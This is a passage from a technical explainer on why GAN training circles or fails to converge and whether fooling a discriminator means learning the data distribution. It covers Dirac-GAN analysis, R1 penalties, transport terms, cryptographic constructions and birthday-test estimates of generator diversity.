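where σ is the sigmoid. Multiplying the first rate by θ and the second by ψ and adding them gives zero, so θ² + ψ² never changes. The pair (θ, ψ) moves around the solution in a circle and never gets any closer.

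Suppose the data is at 0, the generated sample starts at θ = 1, and the score is flat. The discriminator tilts the score so that it rises towards the data, and the generator moves the sample that way. As long as the sample is to the right of the data, each discriminator update makes the slope steeper. The slope is therefore steepest when the sample reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. Once the sample is on the left, the discriminator starts to tilt the score back, but by the time the score is flat again, the sample has reached −1. The same process then repeats in the other direction.

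Finite steps make this worse if both networks update simultaneously. Each step of size h multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h²σ(ψθ)², so the pair (θ, ψ) moves away from the solution however small h is. Near the solution, with h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.125% per step, or about 17% over the roughly 126 steps of a full circle. When the networks updated alternately instead, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

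Several common remedies didn't stop the circling. Using different step sizes for the two networks didn't help. The non-saturating loss does converge when the steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly. In the Wasserstein version, the best critic's slope jumps from −1 to 1 as the sample crosses the data, and a critic given a fixed number of updates can't change that fast. WGAN-GP also failed to converge. It works well on real images, but Mescheder and colleagues didn't explain why.

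Nothing in the loss makes the discriminator flatten its score at the solution. When θ = 0, real and generated samples are at the same point and get the same score whatever the slope ψ, so the loss doesn't depend on ψ. Any remaining slope then pushes a perfect generator away from the data. The same problem could occur with images. If all real and generated images lie on one thin surface, the discriminator's score can keep a slope perpendicular to that surface without affecting the loss.

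### How R1 ends the circling

R1 gives the discriminator a reason to flatten its score, because it penalises the squared slope at real samples. In the Dirac-GAN it adds γψ²/2 to the discriminator's loss, where γ is the weight of the penalty, and the slope then changes at the rate

−θσ(ψθ) − γψ.

The quantity θ² + ψ² now falls at the rate 2γψ², so the pair moves closer to the origin whenever the slope isn't zero. R2 has the same effect here because the score is equally steep everywhere.

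The next table uses Mescheder and colleagues' formula for the motion near the solution, with both networks updating together and h = 0.1.

| Weight γ | Motion near the solution | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | outward spiral | +0.125% |
| 0.1 | inward spiral | −0.38% |
| 1 | inwards without rotation | −5% |
| 10 | slow approach without rotation | −0.25% |

A weak penalty leaves most of the rotation, while a very strong one keeps the score so flat that the generator barely moves. The best weight in this example is 1, the smallest at which the rotation disappears. Instance noise also makes the Dirac-GAN converge, and with this loss the rotation stops once the noise's standard deviation reaches √2.

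Mescheder and colleagues then proved that GANs in general converge with R1 or R2, even if the data lie on a thin surface. They assumed that the generator can match the data distribution exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small departure from that match, and that training starts close to the solution and takes small steps. The proof also doesn't cover the effects of a finite training set.

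Their experiments went beyond what the theorem guarantees. GANs trained without a penalty soon collapsed to a few kinds of image, while R1 allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. On four simple two-dimensional distributions, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than unpenalised training. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* repeats the Dirac-GAN calculation for R3GAN's loss, again showing that training runs in circles without a penalty and converges locally with one.

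### A point that is stable only when both networks train

The end point in the convergence theorem is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by changing alone. Schäfer and colleagues doubt that successful GANs reach such states, since a discriminator with so many weights can probably find some way to improve against most generators. They propose that joint training itself keeps the networks near a state where the generator is good, an effect they call implicit competitive regularisation. They define this as stable points or regions that exist when both networks train together but disappear when one trains against a fixed opponent.

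Their simplest example is a game with the payoff

x² + 10xy + y².

One player chooses x to make this small, and the other chooses y to make it large. Because of the y² term, the second player can always improve against a fixed x by moving y further from zero in the right direction. With x held at 0, y = 0 is the worst choice. Gradient updates to y alone therefore diverge from almost any starting point.

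Now let both players update at once, with step sizes h₁ for x and h₂ for y. The new values are

x − h₁(2x + 10y) and y + h₂(10x + 2y).

With h₁ = 0.09 and h₂ = 0.01, both x and y start at 1. After one step, x is −0.08 and y has risen to 1.12. After two steps, x is −1.07 and y is 1.13. Now x is negative enough for the 10xy term to outweigh the y² term, so y falls to 1.05 and then 0.88. The pair spirals into (0, 0), the point that was worst for the second player when x was held fixed.

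Convergence depends on the step sizes. Each update multiplies (x, y) by a matrix whose spectral radius is the factor by which the distance from (0, 0) changes per step in the long run.

| Step size for x | Step size for y | Spectral radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.96 | converges |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.04 | slowly diverges |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.12 | rapidly diverges |

In all three cases the spectral radius is the square root of

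1 − 2(h₁ − h₂) + 96h₁h₂.

The middle term helps convergence only if x moves faster than y. The last term always hinders convergence and grows with the step sizes, so doubling both step sizes in the first row makes the game diverge.

The y player corresponds to the discriminator, so the game suggests that a slowly learning discriminator can stay near a point that a faster one would leave. Without the x² term, which pulls x back towards zero, the game diverges at every choice of step sizes. The example proves that this kind of stability is possible, but it does not show that the losses of real GANs have the shape it requires.

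Later theory also suggests that joint training can cause instability. In *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) derived the terms that finite steps effectively add to each player's loss when both players use the same small step size. One term favours weights at which the player's own gradient is small. The effect of another depends on the opponent's previous update and on how the two losses are related. In a zero-sum game, it favours weights at which the opponent's next update continues in the direction of its last one. Near the solution of the Dirac-GAN, the first term has no effect and the second produces exactly the outward drift of 0.125% per step. They left tests on real networks to future work.

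### Freezing one network at a checkpoint

Schäfer and colleagues looked for the effect in a real GAN by training one on handwritten digits for 9,000 updates, until it produced good images. They saved both networks and continued from this checkpoint in two ways. When they trained both networks, the losses and image quality stayed fairly stable, although training would eventually have diverged. When they trained only the discriminator, its loss quickly fell to nearly zero.

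They also measured how far the discriminator moved from the checkpoint, both in its weights and in its outputs on 500 real and 500 generated digits. With the same learning rate and number of updates, it moved significantly faster when it trained alone. They concluded that joint training had been keeping it near the checkpoint.

The comparison shows that the checkpoint was not a Nash equilibrium, because the discriminator could still improve a lot on its own. It is weaker evidence that the checkpoint was an attracting point like the one in the quadratic game. The discriminator might move less in joint training only because changes in the generator make its successive updates partly cancel. Training also eventually diverged, so any stability was temporary.

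In a second experiment, they kept the over-trained discriminator fixed and trained the checkpoint generator against it. The over-trained discriminator's loss rose rapidly within a few updates, while the checkpoint discriminator's loss rose only slowly when the generator trained against that one instead. An over-trained discriminator thus scores almost perfectly against the generator it has trained on, but a slightly different generator can fool it.

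Schäfer and colleagues interpret this as a counterattack. In the quadratic game, the second player gains briefly by moving away from zero and then loses when x responds, and they think a GAN's discriminator stays near the checkpoint for a similar reason. A less favourable explanation is that the generator is producing adversarial examples. If the over-trained discriminator has steep slopes in meaningless directions, the generator can fool it with changes that don't improve the digits. The discriminator's loss would rise in both cases, so the rise alone doesn't show which one occurred.

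To strengthen the effect, they used competitive gradient descent, in which each network's update accounts for how the other is about to change. When they tried to over-train a discriminator with it, the result was even harder to fool than the checkpoint discriminator. They then compared training methods on CIFAR-10 by inception score, which is higher when a trained classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across images. The best combination, a Wasserstein loss with competitive gradient descent and no explicit regularisation, scored around 10% higher than WGAN-GP with Adam, although each update took more computation. With the original GAN loss, training was still erratic under little or no explicit regularisation.

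This result weakens the argument that GANs need a slope penalty. It doesn't show that implicit competitive regularisation improved the scores, because competitive gradient descent also damps the networks' circling around the solution, and that damping alone might explain the improvement. Near the solution of the Dirac-GAN, competitive gradient descent makes the distance from the solution shrink by 0.125% per step instead of growing by 0.125%.

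### Whether discriminators learn visible faults first

The quadratic game does not explain why a stable generator should make pictures that look good to people. To explain this, Schäfer and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that the discriminator tends to learn more visually prominent faults sooner. If so, the discriminator would improve slowly against a generator with only inconspicuous faults, and joint training would keep that generator in place. This would also explain how a GAN can produce excellent images even though a perfect discriminator exists, since training would rarely continue long enough in one place to find it.

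They tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-10. They stopped GAN training early at different points to get generators of different quality, then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Each discriminator started from a classifier already trained to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes, to skip the initial phase in which a network learns basic image features. All the discriminators eventually came close to perfect accuracy, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher inception scores.

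The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do other explanations. A poor generator probably has more faults of every kind, including imperceptible ones, so its images should be easier to detect even if visibility plays no part. The test compared whole generators, not individual faults in the same images. The inception score measures quality from a classifier's predictions, and the discriminators were also initialized from a classifier, so they may have been unusually quick to learn the kinds of faults that lower the score. Schäfer and colleagues offered the test only as some empirical evidence and said thorough verification was beyond the scope of their paper.

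Networks are thought to learn systematic patterns quickly because many training examples push the weights in the same direction. But a pattern can be systematic without being visible. If every generated picture is 0.005 too bright, they all push the discriminator's weights the same way, though nobody looking at the pictures would notice.

A linear discriminator shows how far the hypothesis might hold. Weber notes that its weights tend towards a difference between the average real image and the average generated one. If the weights start at zero, a consistent fault contributes to the first change in score in proportion to the sum of its squared pixel differences. That sum is 75 for the covered eye from the earlier comparison of pixel distances and about 0.05 for brightening the whole picture by 0.002, so the covered eye contributes roughly 1,500 times as much. But if every real picture has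 the same fine stripes, shifting them by one pixel gives a sum of 12,288, even though the shift is barely noticeable. The order in which the discriminator learns faults therefore follows the size of this sum, which only sometimes matches how visible they are.

Schwarz and colleagues found that discriminators struggle with weak patterns, whether coarse or fine, which also suggests that detection depends on a pattern's strength. Training would therefore tend to correct the overall layout of a generated photograph before its fainter fine texture. This order often matches what people notice, but the match comes from the statistics of photographs and needn't hold for every fault.

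Other work suggests that discriminators rely too heavily on texture. *Feature Statistics Mixing Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) is based on the presumption that discriminators, like other image classifiers, use texture to tell real from generated images. The method makes the discriminator's output depend less on an image's style, and improved several GANs. Li and colleagues had similarly improved GANs by reducing the discriminator's focus on high frequencies. These gains would be surprising if discriminators already dealt with faults in the order that people notice them. They don't refute the hypothesis, because it is only that the two orders are correlated, and because some texture faults are easy to see.

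None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve asking people how noticeable each of a range of separate faults is and then measuring how soon discriminators learn to detect each one.

Schäfer and colleagues used another toy problem to show what would follow if the hypothesis were true. A tiny generator with 28 weights produces two positive numbers, and the target is (2, 2). Its last layer keeps the product of the two numbers at or below e ≈ 2.72, so it can't reach the target, whose product is 4. If the first number is exactly 2, the second can be at most 1.36. This represents a generator too limited to match its data without error.

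When the discriminator received both numbers at full size, training went in cycles. The generator got one number right, then made it wrong again while correcting the other. The researchers then multiplied the second number by 0.01 before passing it to the discriminator, so that the discriminator would learn errors in it much more slowly. For long periods, the generator then kept the first number at 2 and left the error in the second, though it had no instruction to prioritize the first. The effect appeared in 13 of 20 runs, and in 17 of 20 with competitive gradient descent.

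In the same way, if a GAN's generator can't copy the data exactly, its errors might end up in whatever the discriminator learns last. For images, those errors would be imperceptible only if the discriminator learns features in roughly the order that people notice them. The toy problem has this similarity built in through the factor of 0.01.

### Many equally good generators

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why GANs are hard to train. The adversarial loss measures only how well the generated images as a group match the data. It doesn't specify which latent code should produce which image. If codes and data both follow the same bell curve centred on zero, G(z) = z and G(z) = −z are both perfect generators. For images, there are infinitely many such maps. Lin and colleagues argue that the generator keeps drifting among them during training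 because the loss doesn't favour any one of them.

To make the choice unique, they gave the latent code as many dimensions as the data and added a transport term to the generator's loss,

λ × average of ‖G(z) − z‖² / n,

where n is the number of dimensions and λ is a weight. Among all the maps that produce the data distribution, the term favours the one that moves the codes the least. A classical theorem guarantees that there is only one such map when the codes follow a bell curve. In a one-dimensional test, ordinary GANs learned different maps from different starting weights, while the new method learned the same one each time.

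The effect on ImageNet was large. The next table gives the FID, averaged over two runs, of a 130-million-parameter transformer that generates images in one step, after 20 epochs of training. All runs used R1 and R2 with a weight of 0.25.

| Weight λ of the transport term | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 174.93 |
| 0.1 | 54.92 |
| 0.2 | 53.90 |
| 0.5 | 157.06 |

Without the transport term, training diverged, and changing the weight of R1 and R2 barely helped. If the transport term's weight, λ, is too large, the generator stays too close to copying its input noise, so λ has to decrease during training. After 100 epochs, a constant λ of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while gradually reducing it to 0.01 gave 8.51.

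In these runs, slope penalties weren't enough to train a standard transformer GAN from scratch. This is consistent with the theorem from Mescheder and colleagues, which applies only close to the solution. Their proof allows for a family of generator weights that all produce the data distribution, and shows that training converges to that family. Having many equally good maps therefore doesn't by itself prevent convergence near the solution, though it could still cause trouble further away.

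The experiment is strong evidence that the transport term helps, but less direct evidence for the diagnosis. Besides picking out one map, the term gives the generator a steady gradient that doesn't pass through the discriminator, which could keep the generator's output within a sensible range while the discriminator's slope is unreliable. The one-dimensional test shows that separate runs end with different maps, but not that a single run drifts between them. Other recent GANs train without a transport term, although they use non-standard architectures or pretrained feature networks, so the problem may be more serious for some designs than others.

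### Averaged generators and earlier discriminators

Even with the transport term, Lin and colleagues needed other techniques to reach their best results. One was to keep a running average of the generator's weights, which performed much better than the current weights throughout training. The Dirac-GAN suggests why this can work, since its weights circle the equilibrium and the average of the points on a circle is its centre. Once the averaged generator stopped improving, they copied its weights into the generator they were training, and repeated this after every epoch.

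The other technique was to reload an earlier discriminator. When training stalled, they kept the current generator but replaced the discriminator with a copy saved at an earlier stage, trying a few such copies. They report that this worked surprisingly well. In the stage that introduced reloading, FID fell from 4.81 to 3.98 for the largest one-step model without guidance, and from 4.34 to 2.36 for its two-step version. They also cut the learning rate by more than half in that stage, so reloading may account for only part of the improvement.

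Reloading an earlier discriminator goes against the usual assumption that a better-trained discriminator trains the generator better. The earlier copy has had less training, none of it on the newest generated images, so it probably separates them from real ones less completely and has a more useful slope. It may also still respond to old faults that the later discriminator had stopped penalising. Pathak and Dufour's classifiers, for example, accepted nearly all the images from generators older than the ones they had trained on. The over-trained discriminator in the digit experiment fits the first explanation, but Lin and colleagues didn't test either one.

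Lin and colleagues say that their method doesn't solve the vanishing gradient problem. The transport term determines which map the generator should learn, but the discriminator can still become so good that its gradient no longer helps the generator. Reloading sets the discriminator back but doesn't keep this from recurring, so they had to reload each time training stalled.

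## Whether fooling the discriminator means learning the data distribution

Averaged generators and reloaded discriminators both help a generator keep fooling its discriminator, but fooling it doesn't guarantee that the generator has learned the data distribution. In the 2014 theory, where the discriminator can be any function, a generator that fools the best possible discriminator has learned the distribution exactly. A real discriminator is a network of limited size, and a generator can fool every discriminator up to a given size while its distribution is still far from that of the data.

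### What it means to learn a distribution

A generator has learned the data distribution if its own distribution is within some tolerance of the data distribution, by some measure of distance. The data distribution is the one the training photographs came from, so a generator that only reproduces those photographs hasn't learned it.

Whether a generator has learned the data distribution depends on the measure used. Hardly any image generator has learned anything as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays at its maximum whenever the thin supports of the generated and real distributions fail to align. Theorists mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which is small when the supports are close but don't overlap. By this measure, a generator can learn the distribution even though a perfect discriminator against it exists.

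In many dimensions, the Wasserstein distance can rank a generator that always produces the average point above one that memorises its training samples. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered data from a bell curve in d dimensions, scaled so that each sample has a length of about 1, which puts independent samples about 1.41 apart. They proved that a generator that memorises its training samples stays at least 1.1 from the true distribution, unless the number of samples grows faster than any power of d. A generator that always produced the average point would be at most 1 away.

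A generator can produce good samples without learning the data distribution, for example by making the same flawless picture of a dog every time. Training can also reach a Nash equilibrium without the generator learning the distribution, because what counts as an equilibrium depends on which discriminators are available.

### A list of images that fools every discriminator of a given size

A limited discriminator can miss a large difference between generated samples and data. For example, suppose a, b and c are independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and a generator outputs the products ab, bc and ca. Each output looks like a fair coin flip, and any two look independent. But the product of all three is always 1, so the generator produces only four of the eight possible triples. A discriminator that looks at two values at a time can't tell the outputs from real coin flips, but one that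 multiplies all three soon can.

Arora and colleagues proved something similar for networks. They define the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest gap that any discriminator in a class can achieve between its average outputs on the two. Suppose that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that each discriminator has p parameters. Now draw m images from the data distribution, and let the generator do nothing except pick one of them at random. With high probability, the gap is at most ε for every discriminator in the class if

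m ≥ c p log(Lp/ε) / ε²,

where c is a constant and L limits how fast a discriminator's output changes as its weights change.

The proof works only if there are not too many different discriminators. For a single discriminator chosen in advance, the probability that its average output over m random images differs from the true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. For N discriminators, the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most 2Ne^(−2mε²). A network's weights can vary continuously, but nearby weights give nearly the same outputs, so it is enough to apply this bound to a finite grid of weight settings.

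If a computer stores each of the p parameters in 32 bits, there are at most 2³²ᵖ discriminators, and the total probability falls below 1 once m exceeds about 11p/ε². For a million parameters and a gap of 0.1, that is about 1.1 billion images. With that gap, a discriminator that outputs only 0 or 1 would be right at most 55% of the time on an even mixture of real and generated samples.

Even a list of a billion images is tiny next to the number of possible photographs. Training the discriminator on more real images wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. The list also needn't contain any training images, so a search for copies of them wouldn't reveal that the generator is drawing from a list.

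We can learn little from the guarantee about ordinary memorisation with networks of realistic size. By the same calculation, a generator that memorised ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would be certain to fool discriminators with up to about 1,150 parameters, but larger ones might catch it.

Arora and colleagues also showed that an equilibrium can exist without the generator learning the data distribution. They assumed that a generator can place all its output close to any chosen image. Then, for any data distribution, a mixture of roughly p log(p/ε)/ε² such generators and a discriminator that always outputs ½ form an approximate equilibrium. A single generator with roughly p² parameters can imitate the whole mixture. Each generator in the mixture may produce little more than one image, so the mixture again amounts to the list of images.

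They add that if human vision also works like a network of moderate size, a generator that fools such networks would produce pictures that convince people without having learned the distribution.

### Discriminators matched to the generator

The list of images is a counterexample only if the generator can produce it. A discriminator that only compares averages is usually very weak, since two spikes can have the same average as a bell curve. But if the generator and the data are both bell curves with the same fixed width, comparing averages is enough to tell whether they match.

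Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, generalized this idea into a condition called restricted approximability. It requires that if no discriminator finds a large gap between any two distributions the generators can produce, the Wasserstein distance between them is also small. Fooling such discriminators therefore rules out serious mode dropping.

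Their first main result concerns generators that a network can run backwards. The conditions are strict:

- The latent code has as many dimensions as the data.
- Every weight matrix is invertible, and neither the matrix nor its inverse stretches any vector by more than a fixed factor.
- The nonlinearity is smooth, and its slope never gets close to zero.
- The data distribution is itself one that some generator in the class produces.

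Such a generator can't collapse onto a short list of images. Running it backwards also gives the exact probability density of any image, and a network slightly deeper than the generator can compute the logarithm of that density. The discriminator can therefore use the score log(p/q), where p is the data's density and q the generator's. Its average is KL(p, q) on the data and −KL(q, p) on the generated samples, so the gap between the two is

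KL(p, q) + KL(q, p).

For generators of this kind, the sum is at least a constant times the squared Wasserstein distance, so a small gap means a small distance.

The number of training images needed grows only as a power of the dimension, but the power is high. The error from using n images is at most

√(d⁴ log n / (δ⁴n)),

where δ is the smallest standard deviation of any entry in the latent code. For a 64 × 64 colour picture with δ = 1, bringing this down to 0.1 takes about 10²⁰ images.

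A second theorem covers generators whose code has fewer dimensions than the image, if no two codes give the same image. The divergences above are then infinite, so Bai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both distributions and choose the noise level that gives the tightest bound. A small value of the resulting measure again guarantees a small Wasserstein distance. A small distance gives a much weaker guarantee about the measure, because the upper bound on the measure depends on the sixth root of the distance.

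The hardest requirement to meet is probably that some generator in the class can produce the data exactly. Bai and colleagues themselves infer from how GANs behave on real data that no invertible network of this kind generates real images. In two small experiments that didn't meet the theorems' conditions, with data on a circle and a spiral in the plane, a freshly trained discriminator's gap still rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance.

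They also explain that the generator must be restricted in some way, because an arbitrary network could probably compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones.

### Generators that no efficient discriminator can catch

The billion-image generator needs more parameters than the discriminators it fools, because it has to store the images. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022; a different group from the one behind SSD-GAN) shows that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, even fooling a discriminator much larger than the generator doesn't guarantee that the generator has learned the data distribution.

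The assumption concerns pseudorandom generators, which are functions that stretch a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. Chen and colleagues need a local generator, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, because a small network with a moderate slope can compute each bit. A network for an ordinary pseudorandom generator could be exponentially steep, which would make it more powerful than the discriminators it had to fool.

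Their construction starts from any network H that turns uniform random numbers into a target distribution, such as a distribution of images. It then replaces most of the randomness with pseudorandomness:

1. Draw a latent code of m Gaussian numbers, and pass each one through a steep ramp that turns nearly all of them into +1 or −1.
2. Stretch these m bits into a longer string with the local pseudorandom generator.
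3. Divide the string into groups, and read each group as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1.
4. Feed these numbers into H.

The last two steps would reproduce the target almost exactly if the bits were truly random. But the bits are pseudorandom, and step 2 can produce only 2ᵐ different strings, so the samples cluster around at most 2ᵐ points. Chen and colleagues assume that the target is too diverse for any distribution on 2ᵐ points to approximate it closely. The generator therefore stays at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target, however large m becomes.

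No efficient discriminator can detect this. If one could, running a string of bits through steps 3 and 4 and then through the discriminator would be an efficient way to tell the pseudorandom generator's output from truly random bits, which the assumption rules out. A discriminator counts as efficient if its depth, size and slope grow no faster than some power of m. The constructed generator is only a few layers deeper than H, so the discriminators can be far more complex than the generator and still fail.

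The result describes what happens as m grows, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular network with 88 million parameters would fail at a particular m. It also concerns a generator that Chen and colleagues built by hand, and they think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely ever to produce one like it.

They also suggest that learning in Wasserstein distance may be too strict a requirement. If no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from the data, the output should work as well as real data for every practical purpose. This is a strong reason to judge generators partly by what efficient tests can detect. But it applies only to a generator that fools all such tests, and fooling the discriminators up to one fixed size is a much weaker achievement.

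### An experiment with Goldreich's construction

Goldreich proposed the best-known candidate for a local pseudorandom generator. The construction randomly assigns a few seed bits to each output bit, keeps that assignment fixed, and computes every output bit with the same simple rule. Chen and colleagues used a rule that multiplies three seed bits together, then multiplies the result by the logical AND of two others. The AND matters because outputs that were only products could be distinguishable from random bits, as ab, bc and ca are.

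They stretched 50 seed bits into 200 output bits and trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to tell the outputs from random strings. On new samples, the loss of all four stayed above that of a discriminator that always answers ½, so none had learned anything useful.

A nearly perfect discriminator does exist. The generator can produce at most 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a truly random string has about one chance in 10⁴⁵ of being among them. A program that tried every seed would therefore almost never make a mistake. Modern computers can try 10¹⁵ seeds, though each added seed bit doubles the length of the search. At this size, the experiment shows that standard training fails to find a discriminator, not that finding one is infeasible.

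The theorem depends on the cryptographic assumption, and a proof of that assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP. Failed attacks support the assumption. In January 2022, Chen and colleagues cited proofs that several broad families of algorithms, including algebraic attacks and the kind of search that logic solvers use, can't break Goldreich's construction. A new attack on one candidate would undermine the experiment, but the theorem would still hold if any other local pseudorandom generator remained secure.

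### Why an unconditional proof would be hard

Chen and colleagues also explain why the assumption would be hard to remove. Suppose somebody proved that an explicit generator, which turns m random numbers into slightly more than m log m numbers, fools all discriminators of fixed depth whose size is only a little more than proportional to the length of the output. That proof would settle questions about circuits that complexity theorists had been stuck on for decades.

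If the generator could have produced a given string, a seed that yields the string is an easily checked proof. But any small circuit that could tell whether a string has such a seed noticeably better than chance, on an even mixture of random and generated strings, would itself be a discriminator. So if all small discriminators fail, this question must be hard for all small circuits.

These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and each gate takes a weighted vote of its inputs, much like a unit in a neural network. As of 2022, the best lower bound on the size of such circuits for an explicit problem dated from 1997 and grew only slightly faster than the input length. A slightly stronger bound would separate the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which Chen and colleagues say would be a major breakthrough.

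### How perfect discriminators and undetectable generators can both exist

These results are compatible with the theorems about thin supports. The results show that for every size limit on discriminators, some generator fools all the discriminators within the limit. The theorems show that for every generator with a thin support, some discriminator separates its samples from the data, but that discriminator depends on the generator and may be larger than the limit.

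| Generator | A discriminator that catches it | Why limited discriminators fail |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 0.001 away from the data | A score that jumps between the segments | Their slope is too gentle |
| Random choice from 1.1 billion images | A lookup of every image on the list | A million parameters are too few to recognise the list |
| Goldreich's construction with a long seed | A search through every seed | The search takes exponentially long |

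Slope limits matter for the segments but not for Goldreich's construction. Two different strings of +1s and −1s are at least 2 apart, so a function with a slope of ½ can output 0 on every string the generator produces and 1 on all the others. This function satisfies the Lipschitz limit of a Wasserstein critic, but it is hard to compute.

Training also limits a network, because it finds only some of the functions the network could represent. In trained GANs, though, this has mostly hurt the generator. Newly trained discriminators quickly separated Arjovsky and Bottou's DCGAN samples from photographs, and new classifiers detected nearly all of StyleGAN2's faces. Those generators had at best fooled the discriminators they trained with. They were far from fooling every discriminator of similar size, so the theorems about undetectable generators don't explain their faults.

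Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, divide a trained network's error into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent, statistical error from having finitely many examples, and optimisation error from the training algorithm falling short of the best available solution. Bai and colleagues conjectured that the lack of variety in real GANs comes mainly from optimisation. Fresh discriminators quickly learn to separate generated samples from data, which fits that view because it shows that the generator hasn't minimised its objective. But it doesn't show that better optimisation would restore the missing variety, because a discriminator can succeed by detecting something else, such as an excess of high frequencies.

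### Counting distinct images with the birthday test

The discriminators in these theorems judge one sample at a time, so they can't notice that a generator repeats itself. Repeats show up quickly in a batch. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. If a generator produces N images with equal probability, the chance that a batch of s samples contains a repeat is about

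1 − e^(−s²/2N).

If a generator picks uniformly from N images, the probability that a batch of s samples contains a repeat reaches one half when s is about 1.18√N. The generator that picks from 1.1 billion images would fool any discriminator with a million parameters, yet half of all batches of about 39,000 samples would contain a repeat.

Arora and Zhang (2017) built a test on this fact in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* A generator's output varies continuously, so they looked for near-duplicates instead of identical files. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decided whether any pair showed essentially the same image. They repeated this with different batch sizes. When about half the batches of size s contained a duplicate, they took s² as a rough estimate of the number of distinct images.

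They trained several GANs on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces had about a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which gives an estimate of 160,000 distinct faces, or about 115,000 by the formula above. With batches of 640, the probability rose to 90%, which corresponds to about 89,000 distinct faces. If there were 89,000, 59% of batches of 400 would contain a duplicate, so the two measurements agree reasonably well.

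A mixture of three DCGANs, a method Arora and colleagues proposed to stabilise training, also needed only about 400 samples to produce a duplicate. Adversarially Learned Inference, which trains a second network to map images back to codes, needed 1,000, which gives an estimate of up to a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces didn't match their nearest training photographs, so the generators were repeating new faces.

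On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a Stacked GAN, which had the best inception score they knew of for that dataset. Batches of 50 images were enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships required batches of 500. By the formula, a batch size of 50 corresponds to about 1,800 distinct images, fewer than the 6,000 pictures of cars in the dataset.

Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This resembles the bound from Arora and colleagues, in which the length of the list grows almost in proportion to p, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. A network with millions of parameters can probably memorise 100,000 faces, so its size alone would not necessarily have stopped it from detecting a generator that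 produces so few distinct faces. Arora and Zhang described the experiment as crude and called for more extensive ones.

Uneven probabilities can also make the support look small in this test. If a generator made one particular image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, about 61% of batches of 20 would contain a duplicate, which would suggest only a few hundred distinct images. That generator would still have failed to learn the distribution, but in a different way. Similarly, 43 of 900 bedroom pictures from a DCGAN shared the same noise pattern, while even the most similar pairs among the rest didn't look alike.

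Arora and Zhang judged the numbers for faces against everyday experience, in which most people know thousands of others but no lookalikes except twins. They didn't report running the test on real photographs, which would have been a better comparison. The test also works poorly on blurry images, so they couldn't draw a conclusion about variational autoencoders. Their results are from 2017 and cover generators much weaker than later ones.

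### Whether strong GANs can reproduce their training images

Later GANs have much better FID and recall, which led many researchers to assume that the generators capture the surface on which real images lie. Friedman and Weiss (2024) tested that assumption in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* on several strong generators, including StyleGAN-XL, which has an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet.

If a training image lies on the generator's surface, some latent code must produce it. Friedman and Weiss searched for that code by gradient descent. They started from the closest of about 500 random samples, ran up to 750 steps and repeated the search about four times for each image. As a control, they ran the same search on images the generator had made.

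The search recovered the generated images almost exactly. For training images the error was typically about ten times larger, and the closest match to a photograph of a bird was a realistic picture of a different bird. The search's success on generated images makes it unlikely that the search was too weak, although codes for training images might be harder to find than codes for typical samples. Camera noise can't explain the result, since it would change the pixels slightly but leave the same bird.

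A StyleGAN-XL trained only on herons came about as close to photographs of sports cars as to photographs of herons. It matched the background of a car picture and left out the car. It came even closer to plain coloured squares and to some photographs of house numbers. The generator never produces cars or house numbers, so the distance from an image to the generator's nearest output is a poor measure of what it has learned.

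Distance also doesn't measure how often the generator produces images from each part of its surface. Friedman and Weiss therefore added a little Gaussian noise to the generator's output, which gives every image some probability, and estimated the probability of images the GAN had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL scored −7.27 bits per pixel value, where higher is better. DDPM++, a diffusion model, scored −2.99, although its FID was worse than StyleGAN-XL's (2.92 versus 1.88). A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of every pixel value would score −8.

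This comparison is weaker evidence against GANs than it looks. Friedman and Weiss set the noise level from the average error in reproducing training images, so the low score largely reflects that error. Training with a discriminator also never optimises this probability, whereas other models in the comparison optimise it or something close to it.

Friedman and Weiss also ran a test that doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of model. They computed the same score for images from the generator and checked whether the average for its training images fell within the normal range for sets of 50 generated images. It never did for any of the GANs. If a generator had learned the data distribution, sets of real images would usually fall within that range.

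Together, the searches and the score test are good evidence that these GANs hadn't matched the data distribution closely, but they don't show that the generators lacked variety. Friedman and Weiss accept that modern GANs mostly avoid mode collapse, but argue that they have the deeper problem of misrepresenting almost every part of the distribution.

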